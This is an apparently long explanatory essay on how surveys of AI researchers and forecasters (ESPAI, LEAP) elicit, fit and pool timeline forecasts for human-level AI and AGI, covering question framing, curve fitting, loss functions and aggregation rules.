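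The published forecast follows the same pattern, though it comes from fitted individual curves instead of medians. The halves were almost equal in size, and the combined curve reached 50% after 24 years, in 2047. The headline would have been 17 years (2040) if everyone had received the fixed-probabilities form, and 34 years (2057) if everyone had received the fixed-years form. The choice of form can therefore shift the forecast by up to 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

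That movement is still real. AI Impacts divided respondents between the two forms in both rounds, and Grace and colleagues compared the rounds using only the fixed-probabilities half. The average time to a 50% chance of HLMI, excluding extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years (95% interval 7.6 to 17.4). Even the 2023 half with the later forecast, at 34 years, was below the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

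Comparisons with older surveys are less reliable. Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probabilities form, the usual choice in surveys of HLMI before 2016. ESPAI gave half its respondents a form that produces later dates, so its combined forecast would have been later even if the milestone and the respondents' opinions had been identical. This is another reason to doubt that researchers became more pessimistic between Müller and Bostrom's survey and 2016.

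If one form tends to give dates that are too early and the other dates that are too late, the errors partly cancel, and the average should be more accurate than at least one form and perhaps both. If one form is about right, averaging adds error from the other. Forecasts that have come due might eventually show which is true. For now, the average is a reasonable hedge, but 2047 should be reported with the two dates behind it. Grace and colleagues give only the combined date in their abstract, though they mention the 17 and 34 years in the main text and plot the separate curves in an appendix.

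## Asking what a panel will agree on

People may disagree about whether a broad milestone such as HLMI or FAOL has arrived, however carefully surveyors word it. This matters little for ESPAI, which only collects opinions. But LEAP's organizers also award prizes for accuracy, so they need an outcome to compare the forecasts with. For some broad milestones, they therefore ask what LEAP's own panelists will say at a later date, when a vote count will decide the outcome. The answers are easy to misread, though, and the organizers themselves misreported the first important one.

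### Turning an opinion into an outcome

Prizes for accuracy are meant to encourage people to state what they believe. Murphy and colleagues score yes-or-no forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who thinks an event is 30% likely can expect a score of 0.21 for answering 30%, 0.25 for answering 50% and 0.30 for answering 0%, so the honest answer has the best expected score. Honesty may no longer be the best strategy if large prizes go only to the top performers, as Murphy and colleagues acknowledge, because people then have a reason to give more extreme forecasts.

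Public statistics can settle some of LEAP's questions, such as how many jobs there will be in certain occupations. Others need some judgment. To decide whether AI has "substantially" helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, the organizers planned to use a majority vote of five mathematicians. No official figure exists for the general level of AI, so questions about it have to be settled entirely by vote.

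The alternative, which LEAP also uses, is to leave a question unresolved. One LEAP question is about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies. The organizers call it inherently subjective, and they gave prizes for the most thoughtful explanations instead of the most accurate forecasts. The answers are easy to interpret, but nobody will ever be able to score them. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the question in spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would rank with electricity or the automobile, and a 35% chance that it would rank higher.

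### A share reported as a chance

In LEAP's first wave in the summer of 2025, the organizers described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. With moderate progress, it could handle almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days. With rapid progress, no human freelancer could outperform it, and it could write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in months or less. The descriptions covered many other abilities, from songwriting to washing dishes, and ran to about three pages.

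Panelists then estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030. The average expert's answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

In the November 10, 2025 version of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a "23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. Later that month, critics on an online forum pointed out that panelists had estimated a share of votes, not a probability.

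A forecaster might think there is a 51% chance that AI will advance so dramatically by 2030 that every panelist chooses "rapid", and a 49% chance that AI will barely improve and nobody chooses it. If asked "what percent of panelists will choose rapid progress?", the forecaster could naturally answer 100%, because that is the most likely share. The probability-weighted average of the two possible shares is 51%, although the forecaster is certain that the vote won't come out anywhere near that.

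The better answer depends on the scoring. LEAP uses squared error for estimates of this kind, which makes the average, 51%, the best answer. If the penalty were simply the size of the error, 100% would be better. Few people are likely to work this out during a survey, especially after reading three pages of scenarios.

Conversely, different beliefs can produce the same answer. A second forecaster might be certain that AI will fall between moderate and rapid, and that 51% of the panel will call it rapid. This forecaster also answers 51%, but sees no chance of an unmistakably rapid outcome.

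Election forecasters face the same difficulty. Barnfield et al. explain that forecasters need to know the variance of their vote share estimates to turn them into a probability of winning with any precision. Suppose a forecast gives a candidate 52% of the vote in a two-way race, with errors that follow a bell curve. The candidate has about a 98% chance of winning if the typical error (the standard deviation) is one percentage point, but about a 58% chance if it is ten points. LEAP's panelists gave only the share, so we can't convert their forecasts into probabilities this way.

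We can at least see how much a panelist's own probability of rapid progress could vary for the same answer. For a panelist who answers 23% for "rapid", the table shows how likely the panelist thinks rapid progress is under different beliefs about the vote, assuming that 23% is the panelist's average expectation.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Implied chance of rapid progress |
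|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 15% | 11% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

For the third row, the calculation is 0.11 × 90% + 0.89 × 15%, or about 23%. The answer equals the probability of rapid progress only in the first row, where the panel is unanimous and always right. A few mistaken votes can make the two numbers very different when rapid progress is unlikely.

If panelists reported their average expectations, the 23% is exactly the probability that a panelist picked at random in December 2030 will choose "rapid". This is a meaningful quantity, but a reader is unlikely to interpret the original sentence this way.

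It is also unclear how many panelists answered the question as it was asked. One forecaster who took part admitted reading it as the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. A footnote in the report also described the question in terms of probability. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped another LEAP question, about AI in classrooms, because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

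The confusion also makes it harder to compare groups. Members of the public gave "rapid" an average of 26%, slightly more than the experts, although they expected less progress on most other questions. They may have been more optimistic in this one respect, or some of them may have had no idea how the panel would vote and given each scenario about a third, which would pull an average up from 23% toward 33%.

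### What the organizers said in reply

The critics also complained that some of the published descriptions of the question left out the words "best match". A panelist who expects even less progress than the slow scenario describes must still favor "slow", so a vote for a scenario isn't a prediction that everything in it will happen. They also objected that the slow scenario is itself ambitious. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and a respondent who sees this as the minimum may raise all of their expectations.

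One of the report's authors accepted the first point and promised to restore the qualifier. The author replied to the second that other people thought the slow scenario had already been achieved. If so, that is a fairly good argument for settling the question by vote, since people who can't agree on what AI does today are unlikely to agree in 2030. But we still don't know whether the scenarios influenced the answers. To find out, the organizers would have to give some panelists a less ambitious slow scenario and compare the results.

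Their main defense was that forecasts must be checked against an outcome to learn which groups are accurate. This is a good reason to ask about a future vote, but it doesn't explain why they asked for a share. They could have asked for the probability that more than half of the panel would choose "rapid" and checked that in 2030 too. The forecaster in the example above would then answer 51%.

They also argued that a panel is more trustworthy than any one member. A stubborn panelist who would call progress rapid whatever happens can still honestly forecast what everyone else will say. This is a real advantage of the method, but a single number still mixes the panelist's expectations about AI with expectations about the other voters. One critic suggested asking panelists directly for the chance of each scenario and separately for a forecast of the vote, which the organizers can score.

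Finally, the authors said the mistake had little effect on the report, whose five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence. This seems fair for the report as a whole. But the 23% was one of the figures they used to show that experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do, and it is easy to quote on its own.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected the wording. The revised report says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. This wording matches the question respondents were asked, although no correction can show what each of them had in mind.

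### A majority vote on AGI

The institute used a better format in LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. They then said when they would expect this to happen, if it does.

The first answer is an ordinary probability, because a majority either agrees or doesn't. The threshold also removes most of the error that mistaken votes would cause. In every row of the table above, a majority chooses "rapid" if progress is rapid and only a minority does if it isn't, so the chance of a majority choosing "rapid" equals the chance of rapid progress. The two would still differ if the panel were slow to recognize AGI or declared it too early.

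In the text of its summary, the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote in the same summary defines AGI differently, as a system on the market that does better than the best human at nearly all non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from a very good professional to the best one, but it drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. The footnote looks like a loose paraphrase, and panelists probably saw the two-part version, since the institute presents that one alongside the question and reports the results "according to this definition".

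AGI is a different milestone from HLMI on either definition. It requires no physical skills, so a system could qualify without being able to fix a pipe or change a dressing. On the two-part definition, the system may also cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI has to be cheaper than one. These differences make AGI easier to reach, but it is harder in that the system has to be on sale and a majority of the panel has to agree that it meets the definition.

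Scoring is less of an advantage here than for the 2030 question. Few of today's panelists will be alive to collect a prize in 2099, and by then "LEAP panelists" will have to mean a later group. Murphy and colleagues mention methods that reward people without waiting for the outcome, by comparing their forecasts with those of other participants. These methods make it possible to pay for a long-range forecast, but they can't show that it was right.

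### Dates that depend on an "if"

The median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median forecasts were a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but their median year for agreement was slightly earlier, 2047.

The years are conditional, because they leave out every future in which the panel doesn't agree before 2100. Leaving those futures out can only make the dates earlier. To get the overall chance of agreement by a given year, we have to multiply:

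P(agreement by year *t*) = P(agreement before 2100) × P(agreement by year *t*, given agreement before 2100)

| Year | Chance if the panel agrees before 2100 | Multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

So the overall chance reaches 40% in about 2050, and 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). A straight line between the last two rows puts the 50% point in 2057 or 2058. The institute's heading gives a median forecast of AGI "by 2050" without the condition, which makes the forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

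The size of the correction depends on the answer to the first part of the question. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of agreement before 2100, their overall chance reaches 50% only in the year when their conditional chance reaches 83%. A forecaster who gives less than 50% has no median date this century, but still has to name a year for the second part. Readers who see only that year can't tell whether the forecaster thinks agreement this century is likely.

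The multiplied figures are also approximate because 80% and 2050 are the median answers to different parts of the question, and may come from different people. The next table shows two invented panels of three people. In both, the median chance of agreement before 2100 is 80% and the median conditional chance by 2050 is 50%.

| Panel and member | Agreement before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
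|---|---|---|---|
| First panel, A | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| First panel, B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| First panel, C | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Second panel, D | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Second panel, E | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Second panel, F | 50% | 20% | 10% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40% for both panels, but the median member's overall chance is 25% in the first panel and 45% in the second. LEAP's experts could show a similar gap, so the 20%, 40% and 60% are only a rough guide. The institute could do better by multiplying each person's two answers and then pooling the results.

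The condition also makes it risky to compare these dates with ESPAI's. The LEAP superforecasters' median year for AGI and the 2023 ESPAI date for HLMI are both 2047, but only by coincidence. The ESPAI date is the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving, without assuming that it arrives this century. For LEAP's superforecasters, the same multiplication gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, and their milestone leaves out physical work.

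## Fitting a curve to three answers

ESPAI's team can't average the raw answers, because half of the respondents give years and the other half give probabilities. On the fixed-years form, the last date is 40 years away for HLMI but 50 for FAOL, a difference that Grace and colleagues say began as a mistake and was kept for consistency. Adamczewski adds that the dates also change between surveys, because "within 10 years" meant 2032 in one and 2033 in the next. Fitting a complete curve for each person solves these problems, because it gives a probability for any year and a year for any probability.

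The drawback is that the analyst supplies most of each curve. Respondents give only three numbers and never see the curve the team later fits to those numbers.

Some answers can't be points on any cumulative curve. In 2023, Grace and colleagues removed 555 sets of answers because the probabilities fell over time. They removed another 117 because the probabilities added up to 100% and the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. These people were probably dividing 100% among the three dates. Including incomplete and non-numerical answers, they excluded about 1,360 of 17,793, or 8%.

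### Two adjustable numbers

The gamma distribution describes a waiting time *t* with the density

*f*(*t*) = *t*ᵏ⁻¹ exp(−*t*/θ) / (Γ(*k*) θᵏ)

where *k* is the shape, θ is the scale, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The cumulative curve *F*(*t*) is the area under this density from zero to *t*.

The scale θ stretches the curve in time, so doubling it doubles the number of years to every percentile. The shape *k* determines how the chance that the milestone arrives in the coming year, if it hasn't yet, changes over time. This chance is constant when *k* is 1, and starts near zero and grows when *k* is larger. When *k* is a whole number, the gamma gives the waiting time for the *k*th in a series of random events that come θ years apart on average. A shape of 3 would suit someone who thinks HLMI needs three more unpredictable breakthroughs, but there is no evidence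 that researchers generally think this way. Grace and colleagues used the gamma in the 2016 round without giving a reason, and Adamczewski knows of no strong argument for it or for any other family.

Because the scale only stretches the curve, the ratio between two percentiles depends on the shape alone. The invented respondent from the beginning answered 5, 20 and 50 years, so the 50% date is four times as far away as the 10% date. That ratio gives a shape of about 1.5, and the scale is then set to put the 50% point at 20 years. With both parameters fixed, the curve reaches 90% at 53 years instead of 50. The fit is good only because these answers happen to lie close to a gamma curve.

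An expert might give a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 100. This person might think that current methods will probably succeed fairly soon, but that the search could take a century if those methods fail. A gamma curve that fits the first two answers must have a shape of about 4.5 and a scale of about 4.8 years. That curve reaches 90% after only 35 years and 99.9996% by year 100, so no gamma curve passes through all three points.

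### Choosing where to miss

The analyst needs a rule for deciding which imperfect curve is best. This rule is a loss function, a formula that measures how far a curve is from the answers, and the software looks for the shape and scale that make it as small as possible. If *p*ᵢ is the probability in the respondent's answer and *p̂*ᵢ is the curve's probability at the same date, the squared error that ESPAI's authors used is

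L = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ)²

Adamczewski prefers the log loss:

L = −Σ [*p*ᵢ log *p̂*ᵢ + (1 − *p*ᵢ) log(1 − *p̂*ᵢ)]

The two formulas give very different curves for the second respondent.

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years | Years until 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent's answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | 20 |
| Gamma with the smallest squared error (shape 4.5, scale 4.8) | 10% | 50% | 99.9996% | 20 |
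| Gamma with the smallest log loss (shape 1.1, scale 37) | 20% | 37% | 92% | 29 |

The first curve has the lower squared error (0.010 versus 0.027), but the second has the lower log loss (1.42 versus 2.27).

The first curve has the smaller squared error because no curve can rise above 100%. Overshooting a 90% answer therefore adds at most 0.10², or 0.01, to the total, and so does undershooting a 10% answer, while a miss at 50% can add as much as 0.25. The total is often smallest when the curve fits two answers exactly and misses an outer one. In some of the worst fits Adamczewski plotted from the real data, the gamma went through two points and completely missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer.

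In one of his examples, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. In odds, this is a 777-fold change, from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, though the difference is only about ten percentage points. (The 99.98% must be truncated rather than rounded, since exactly 99.98% would be about 5,000 to 1.) The fit nearly eliminated the respondent's one-in-ten chance of waiting longer than 150 years. Log loss prevents this because the term log(1 − *p̂*) goes to minus infinity as the curve approaches 100%.

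Adamczewski estimates that squared error produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined, although most of its curves are close to those from log loss. He calls log loss the appropriate choice, which seems right for anyone who cares about very early or very late arrival. But in the table, log loss moves the second respondent's 50% date from 20 years to 29, so someone who only wants the 50% date might reasonably prefer squared error.

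### Curves that pass through every answer

Adamczewski avoided this choice by replacing the gamma with what he calls flexible distributions, which pass exactly through any number of points and stay smooth between them. He developed them himself using interpolation theory, and their mathematics and algorithms are proprietary. His code calls a paid service, but the repository includes a copy of every fitted curve that the ESPAI analysis needs. Other researchers can therefore check his results and see each curve, but they have no published formula that explains its shape.

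He writes that he knows of no other solution, and that even the generalized gamma, which has three parameters, doesn't seem able to match three arbitrary points. One published candidate is the shifted log-logistic distribution, which three percentiles fully determine. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) uses it to fit expert judgments. The distribution needn't start at zero, though, and for the respondent who answered 5, 20 and 50 years, it gives a 3% chance that HLMI had arrived before the survey. In their survey on subjective experience in AI, Dreksler and colleagues tried a sequence of distributions to find one that accurately matched each person's answers.

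The answers may also be too imprecise to justify an exact match. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) recommends allowing for imprecision in what experts report, for example by treating a stated percentile as possibly 2.5 points too high or too low. By that standard, the gamma's 88% at 50 years is close enough to the first respondent's 90%. People who answer 5, 20 and 50 are clearly rounding, and fitting a curve exactly through those points treats the rounding as part of their belief. The 99.98%, however, is much too far off for rounding to explain.

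The choice of curve and loss function had little effect on the pooled forecast. Adamczewski compared the gamma with his flexible curves, the generalized gamma, and the Weibull (another standard curve for waiting times), and fitted the standard families with both loss functions. He suggests that the effect was small because most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but says in a footnote that he does not "fully understand" it, given that several of the errors are in the same direction.

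Simple arithmetic probably explains part of this. A curve that overshoots someone's 90% answer is at most 10 points too high at that date. If this happened to 15% of respondents in the same year, the average would rise by at most 1.5 points. The pooled HLMI curve climbs about two points a year between 2027 and 2047, so that would move a date by less than a year. The errors can be larger between the dates people gave. At 50 years, the second respondent's gamma curve is at 99%, while a straight line between the answers gives 65%. But the curves fit badly in different years for different people, and a missed 10% answer can pull the average down while a missed 90% answer pushes it up. This rough argument doesn't rule out larger effects on a question where many people gave answers that are hard to fit in similar ways.

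### Zeros, hundreds and "never"

A better curve can't supply information that the answers lack. At least 15% of respondents to the fixed-years form of the FAOL question gave a 0% chance within 50 years, and so also within 10 and 20. A gamma curve is above zero from the start, so it can't match these answers exactly, but it can come arbitrarily close. Curves that stay near zero for 100 years or for 10,000 both fit almost perfectly. Unless the analyst adds a rule, the date depends on where the fitting software happens to stop.

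Answers of 100% cause the same difficulty at the other end of the scale, and they are common for nearer milestones. More than a quarter of respondents were certain that machines would be able to do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. A gamma curve never quite reaches 100%, but the difference is too small to matter when the team averages probabilities. It matters more for pooling methods that use odds, because a probability of 100% corresponds to infinite odds.

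"Never" isn't a number, so every survey team needs a rule for it. In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced it with the highest number of years that any other respondent gave, and they later switched to 100,000,000 years. They report that the results were insensitive to the upper limit, and squared error helps explain why. Suppose a person gives 10% at 20 years, 50% at 60, and "never" for 90%. The best gamma passes through the first two points and reaches 90% after about 135 years. Its squared error at the third point is 0.01 whether "never" stands for a thousand years or a hundred million, so the "never" answer has effectively no influence on the curve.

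A fit that uses log loss, by contrast, has to stay near 90% at 100,000,000 years. This flattens the earlier part of the curve, so the chance within 60 years falls from 50% to about 30%. Neither curve represents the person's answers fairly.

Other teams removed "never" answers. Müller and Bostrom asked 170 respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, and 2, 7 and 28 of them, respectively, ticked "never". Müller and Bostrom left these answers out when they calculated the averages. They could have kept them for the medians by ranking "never" after every year. The median 90% date would then have been at about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, which would be later than the published 2075 unless many people answered 2075.

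An answer in the thousands of years is harder to interpret. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, fitted gamma curves by least squares to forecasts from attendees of three AI conferences. They took any answer above 5,000 years to mean "never" and discarded it. Some respondents confirmed this reading in their comments. In the scenarios where AI can do 99% of the tasks people are paid to do, the rule removed 15 of the 164 people who completed the survey, so the published forecasts for those scenarios leave out the most skeptical 9% of respondents. Keeping the huge numbers would have greatly inflated a mean of years, but a fitted curve or a median can accommodate them.

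### Beyond the last question

After the last answer, the curve depends entirely on the chosen family. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* illustrates this with three standard distributions that all pass through the same expert judgments but have very different tails. The FAOL answers show how much this can matter. The next table extends three common curves through two of the median fixed-years answers, 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50. (In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve.)

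| Family | Chance within 100 years | Years until 50% | Years until 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 31% | 140 | 280 |
| Gamma | 29% | 160 | 370 |
| Log-normal | 24% | 230 | 1,050 |

All three curves fit the answers, and flexible curves would be just as unconstrained after year 50. The table doesn't contradict Adamczewski's finding that the choice of curve family has little effect on the pooled curve. The probabilities at 100 years are only seven points apart, but these curves rise so slowly that a difference of a few points can shift a date by decades. A late FAOL date is therefore much less reliable than a probability for a year that the survey asked about.

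All of these families also rise toward 100%, so every fitted curve makes eventual arrival certain. If someone sees a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives, their curve should level off at 80%, which no gamma curve can do. In the survey on subjective experience, AI researchers gave an average 29% chance of "never", which leaves at most 71% for all future dates, but the average of their fitted curves reaches 83% by 2200.

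Surveyors could avoid this by asking for the chance of "never" separately and multiplying the fitted curve by the remaining probability, much as with LEAP's two-part AGI question. But ESPAI has only the three answers. For HLMI, people who got the fixed-years form could still allow for "never" by giving low probabilities, which keep their curves low for the first 40 years. The forced arrival therefore mainly affects later dates, such as the 80% point in 2110.

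## Ways of combining the curves

Once each respondent has a curve, the survey team has to combine the curves into one. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities in each year, a rule called the linear pool that forecasters use in many fields. Other rules are nearly as easy to compute, and changing the rule can move the dates much further than replacing the gamma with another family of curves.

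In a hypothetical example, Expert A gives a 10% chance of the milestone by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2045. Expert B gives the same three probabilities for 2045, 2075 and 2125. A would be fairly surprised if the milestone came after 2045, and B would be just as surprised if it came before then.

### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the height of expert *i*'s curve in year *t* and there are *n* experts, averaging probabilities gives

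*G*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)] / *n*

In 2045, A's curve is at 90% and B's is at 10%, so the pool is at 50%.

To average years, start from a probability instead. If *Q*ᵢ(*p*) is the year in which expert *i*'s curve reaches probability *p*, the pool reaches *p* in the year

*R*(*p*) = [*Q*₁(*p*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*p*)] / *n*

A reaches 50% in 2035 and B in 2075, so the pool reaches 50% in 2055, ten years later than under the other rule. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call the two rules vertical and horizontal averaging, which is how they look on a graph.

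The table uses straight lines between each expert's answers, with B's curve assumed to be at about 2% in 2031 and A's assumed to have reached 100% by 2112.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 | 15 |
| Expert B | 2045 | 2075 | 2125 | 80 |
| Averaging probabilities | 2031 | 2045 | 2112 | 81 |
| Averaging years | 2037.5 | 2055 | 2085 | 47.5 |

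Disagreement about dates widens the pool when we average probabilities, but not when we average years. When we average years, the pool's width is the average of the experts' own widths (15 and 80 years). If B moved all three dates a century later, the pool would move 50 years later but be no wider. When we average probabilities, the pool covers both the years A expects and the years B expects. It is therefore slightly wider here than even B's forecast, and the same move by B would widen it by about a century.

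Averaging years can also give a period more probability than either expert does. In this example it gives about a 36% chance that the milestone arrives between 2045 and 2065, while A gives those 20 years at most 10% and B gives them about 27%. This is reasonable if A and B err in opposite directions and the truth is likely to be in between, but less so if they hold rival theories of how AI will develop and one theory is roughly right.

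### Multiplying the odds

A third rule works with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 90% chance means odds of 9, and a 10% chance means odds of 1/9. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everybody's odds together and takes the *n*th root:

*O*(*t*) = [*F*₁(*t*) / (1 − *F*₁(*t*)) × … × *F*ₙ(*t*) / (1 − *F*ₙ(*t*))]^(1/*n*)

The pooled probability is then *O*(*t*) / (1 + *O*(*t*)). In 2045, the experts' odds multiply to 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the pooled probability is again 50%.

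The results differ more when one expert is nearly certain. For 2035, A's probability is 50%, while B's answers show only that B's is below 10%. If B's curve is at 1%, the geometric mean of odds gives about 9% and the mean of probabilities gives 25.5%. If B's curve is at 0.1%, the geometric mean falls to about 3%, but the mean of probabilities barely changes, to 25.05%.

Sources disagree about how much an extreme forecast should influence the pool. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. It argues for the plain average, 5.5%, over the geometric mean of odds, 3.2%. The plain average is correct if one of the two experts is right and each is equally likely to be. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean's behavior theoretically appealing, but only for people who take extreme forecasts at face value.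 If someone who says 0.1% is usually overconfident, a rule that gives their forecast more weight makes the pool worse.

### A third expert and the median

Suppose expert C now gives 2050, 2060 and 2080. Median pooling takes the middle of the three experts' values:

*M*(*t*) = median of *F*₁(*t*), …, *F*ₙ(*t*)

| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 2030 | 2035 | 2045 |
| Expert B | 2045 | 2075 | 2125 |
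| Expert C | 2050 | 2060 | 2080 |
| Averaging probabilities | 2032 | 2055 | 2100 |
| Averaging years | 2042 | 2057 | 2083 |
| Median pooling | 2045 | 2060 | 2080 |

Each entry in the median row is the middle year in its column. That year is B's at 10% and C's at 50% and 90%, because the curves of B and C cross in the early 2050s.

Taking the median probability in each year gives the same pooled curve as taking the median year for each probability. With three experts, the median probability reaches 50% in the year when the second expert reaches 50%, and that year is also the median of the three experts' years for 50%. The same is true for any other probability and any odd number of experts, as long as their curves keep rising.

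Adamczewski relied on this property and guessed that it was "probably a theorem", though he hadn't found a proof. Hora, Fransen and colleagues had already proved in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013) that the two medians agree under certain conditions. Taylor and Meng later proved that the median of an odd number of curves is the same at any angle between vertical and horizontal.

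With an even number of forecasts, the usual convention is to average the two middle values, and the result again depends on the direction of averaging. For A and B alone, the median is 2045 in one direction and 2055 in the other. In a survey with 1,714 respondents, the two middle values are normally so close that the direction makes little difference.

One extreme forecast has little effect on the median. If B changed the 90% answer from 2125 to 3125, the median would stay at 2080, but the average of years at 90% would jump from 2083 to 2417. The average of probabilities would reach 90% in about 2600 instead of 2100, since it can't get there until B's curve reaches 70%.

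But the median can also be too stable, or change abruptly. If 51 people say 5% and 49 say 95%, the median is 5%. If two of the 51 switch to 95%, the median becomes 95%, though the average rises by less than two points. This matters for FAOL, where respondents split into two such clusters for some years.

### Why good forecasts can make an underconfident pool

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a probability of *x*% happen about *x*% of the time. For forecasts of dates, we can check this by looking up the height of their curve at the date each event happened. Over many events, these heights should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% if the forecaster is calibrated. One event in ten should happen before the forecaster's 10% date, and one in ten after the 90% date.

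Averaging the curves of several calibrated forecasters produces an underconfident pool. The pool's height at the moment of arrival is the average of the forecasters' heights, and averages bunch toward the middle. For example, one die shows a 1 or a 6 a third of the time, but two dice average 1 or 6 only once in 18 throws. Events therefore fall outside the pool's 10% and 90% dates less often than they should.

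*Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities* (Hora, 2004) showed that averaging the probabilities of well-calibrated experts can only reduce calibration. Ranjan and Gneiting proved a similar result for yes-or-no events in 2010, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) gave a general version along the lines of the argument above. Gneiting and Ranjan assume that the forecasters sometimes differ, that each has a fixed, positive weight, and that each one's heights have the same variance as an even spread from 0% to 100%. They don't assume that the forecasters' errors are independent.

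A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the quantity to forecast is the sum of two independent parts, each following the same bell curve. One expert sees the first part, the other sees the second, and each uses the correct bell curve for the part they can't see. Each expert's range from 10% to 90% contains the outcome 80% of the time, as it should. If we average their probabilities, the pooled forecast's range from 10% to 90% contains the outcome 96% of the time.

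The theorem does not apply to overconfident experts. If both experts in the model report only half of their real uncertainty, their own ranges contain the outcome 48% of the time. The range of the averaged probabilities contains it about 80% of the time, because the pool's extra width happens to cancel the experts' overconfidence almost exactly.

| How often the 10%–90% range contains the outcome | Honest experts | Experts who report half their uncertainty |
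|---|---|---|
| Each expert alone | 80% | 48% |
| Averaging probabilities | 96% | 80% |
| Averaging quantiles | 93% | 64% |

In these forecasts, a quantile is the year by which an expert gives human-level AI a certain probability of arriving, so averaging quantiles means averaging the experts' years at each probability. This produces a narrower pooled forecast in both columns of the table, which helps when the experts are well calibrated and hurts when they are overconfident.

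Hora found the same benefit when averaging probabilities from real experts, who were overconfident. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the number of experts grew from one to five or six, and only modestly after that. If AI researchers behave similarly, the thousands of people in ESPAI make the average more precise, but most of the gain in calibration would have come from the first five or six.

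*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) proves that averaging experts' quantiles gives a distribution with the same mean as averaging their probabilities, but a lower variance. This holds whether or not the experts are calibrated, as long as their forecasts have a mean and a variance. In the paper's data on economists' forecasts of growth and inflation, averaging quantiles did better both when the averaged probabilities were underconfident and when they were overconfident.

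Other data suggest the opposite. In *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, Cooke (2022) examined 49 studies of expert judgment. In 28 of them, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the average of quantiles was accurate. According to the review by Taylor and Meng, each rule did better in some studies of electricity price forecasts. Forecasts of wave height showed little difference between the rules. Taylor and Meng propose averaging at an angle between those of the two rules, chosen from past results.

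No one can check HLMI forecasts against past results, because there are none. The best clue is probably the old finding that people asked to supply values for given probabilities, as in the fixed-probabilities half of ESPAI, tend to give ranges that are too narrow. If that holds for AI researchers, averaging probabilities is a sensible default, despite the theorem against it.

Hora and colleagues also give some theoretical support for the median. When experts are independent and well calibrated, the median is better calibrated than the average of their probabilities. If their curves also have the same basic shape, the median is sharper too. But experts who work in the same field and attend the same conferences are unlikely to be independent.

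### Pushing a pool away from 50%

If a pool is underconfident, one remedy is to sharpen it by moving its probabilities toward 0% or 100%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

*S*(*p*) = *p*ᵃ / [*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ]

The formula raises the odds of the pooled probability to the power *a*, so 50% always stays at 50%. With *a* = 1, the pooled probability doesn't change. With *a* = 2.5, a pooled probability of 60% becomes 73%.

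One reason to sharpen is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone who should say 99% can easily say 79% by mistake but can't say 119%, so errors pull the average toward the middle. This shouldn't affect the median, so Baron and colleagues were puzzled to find that sharpening improved medians too.

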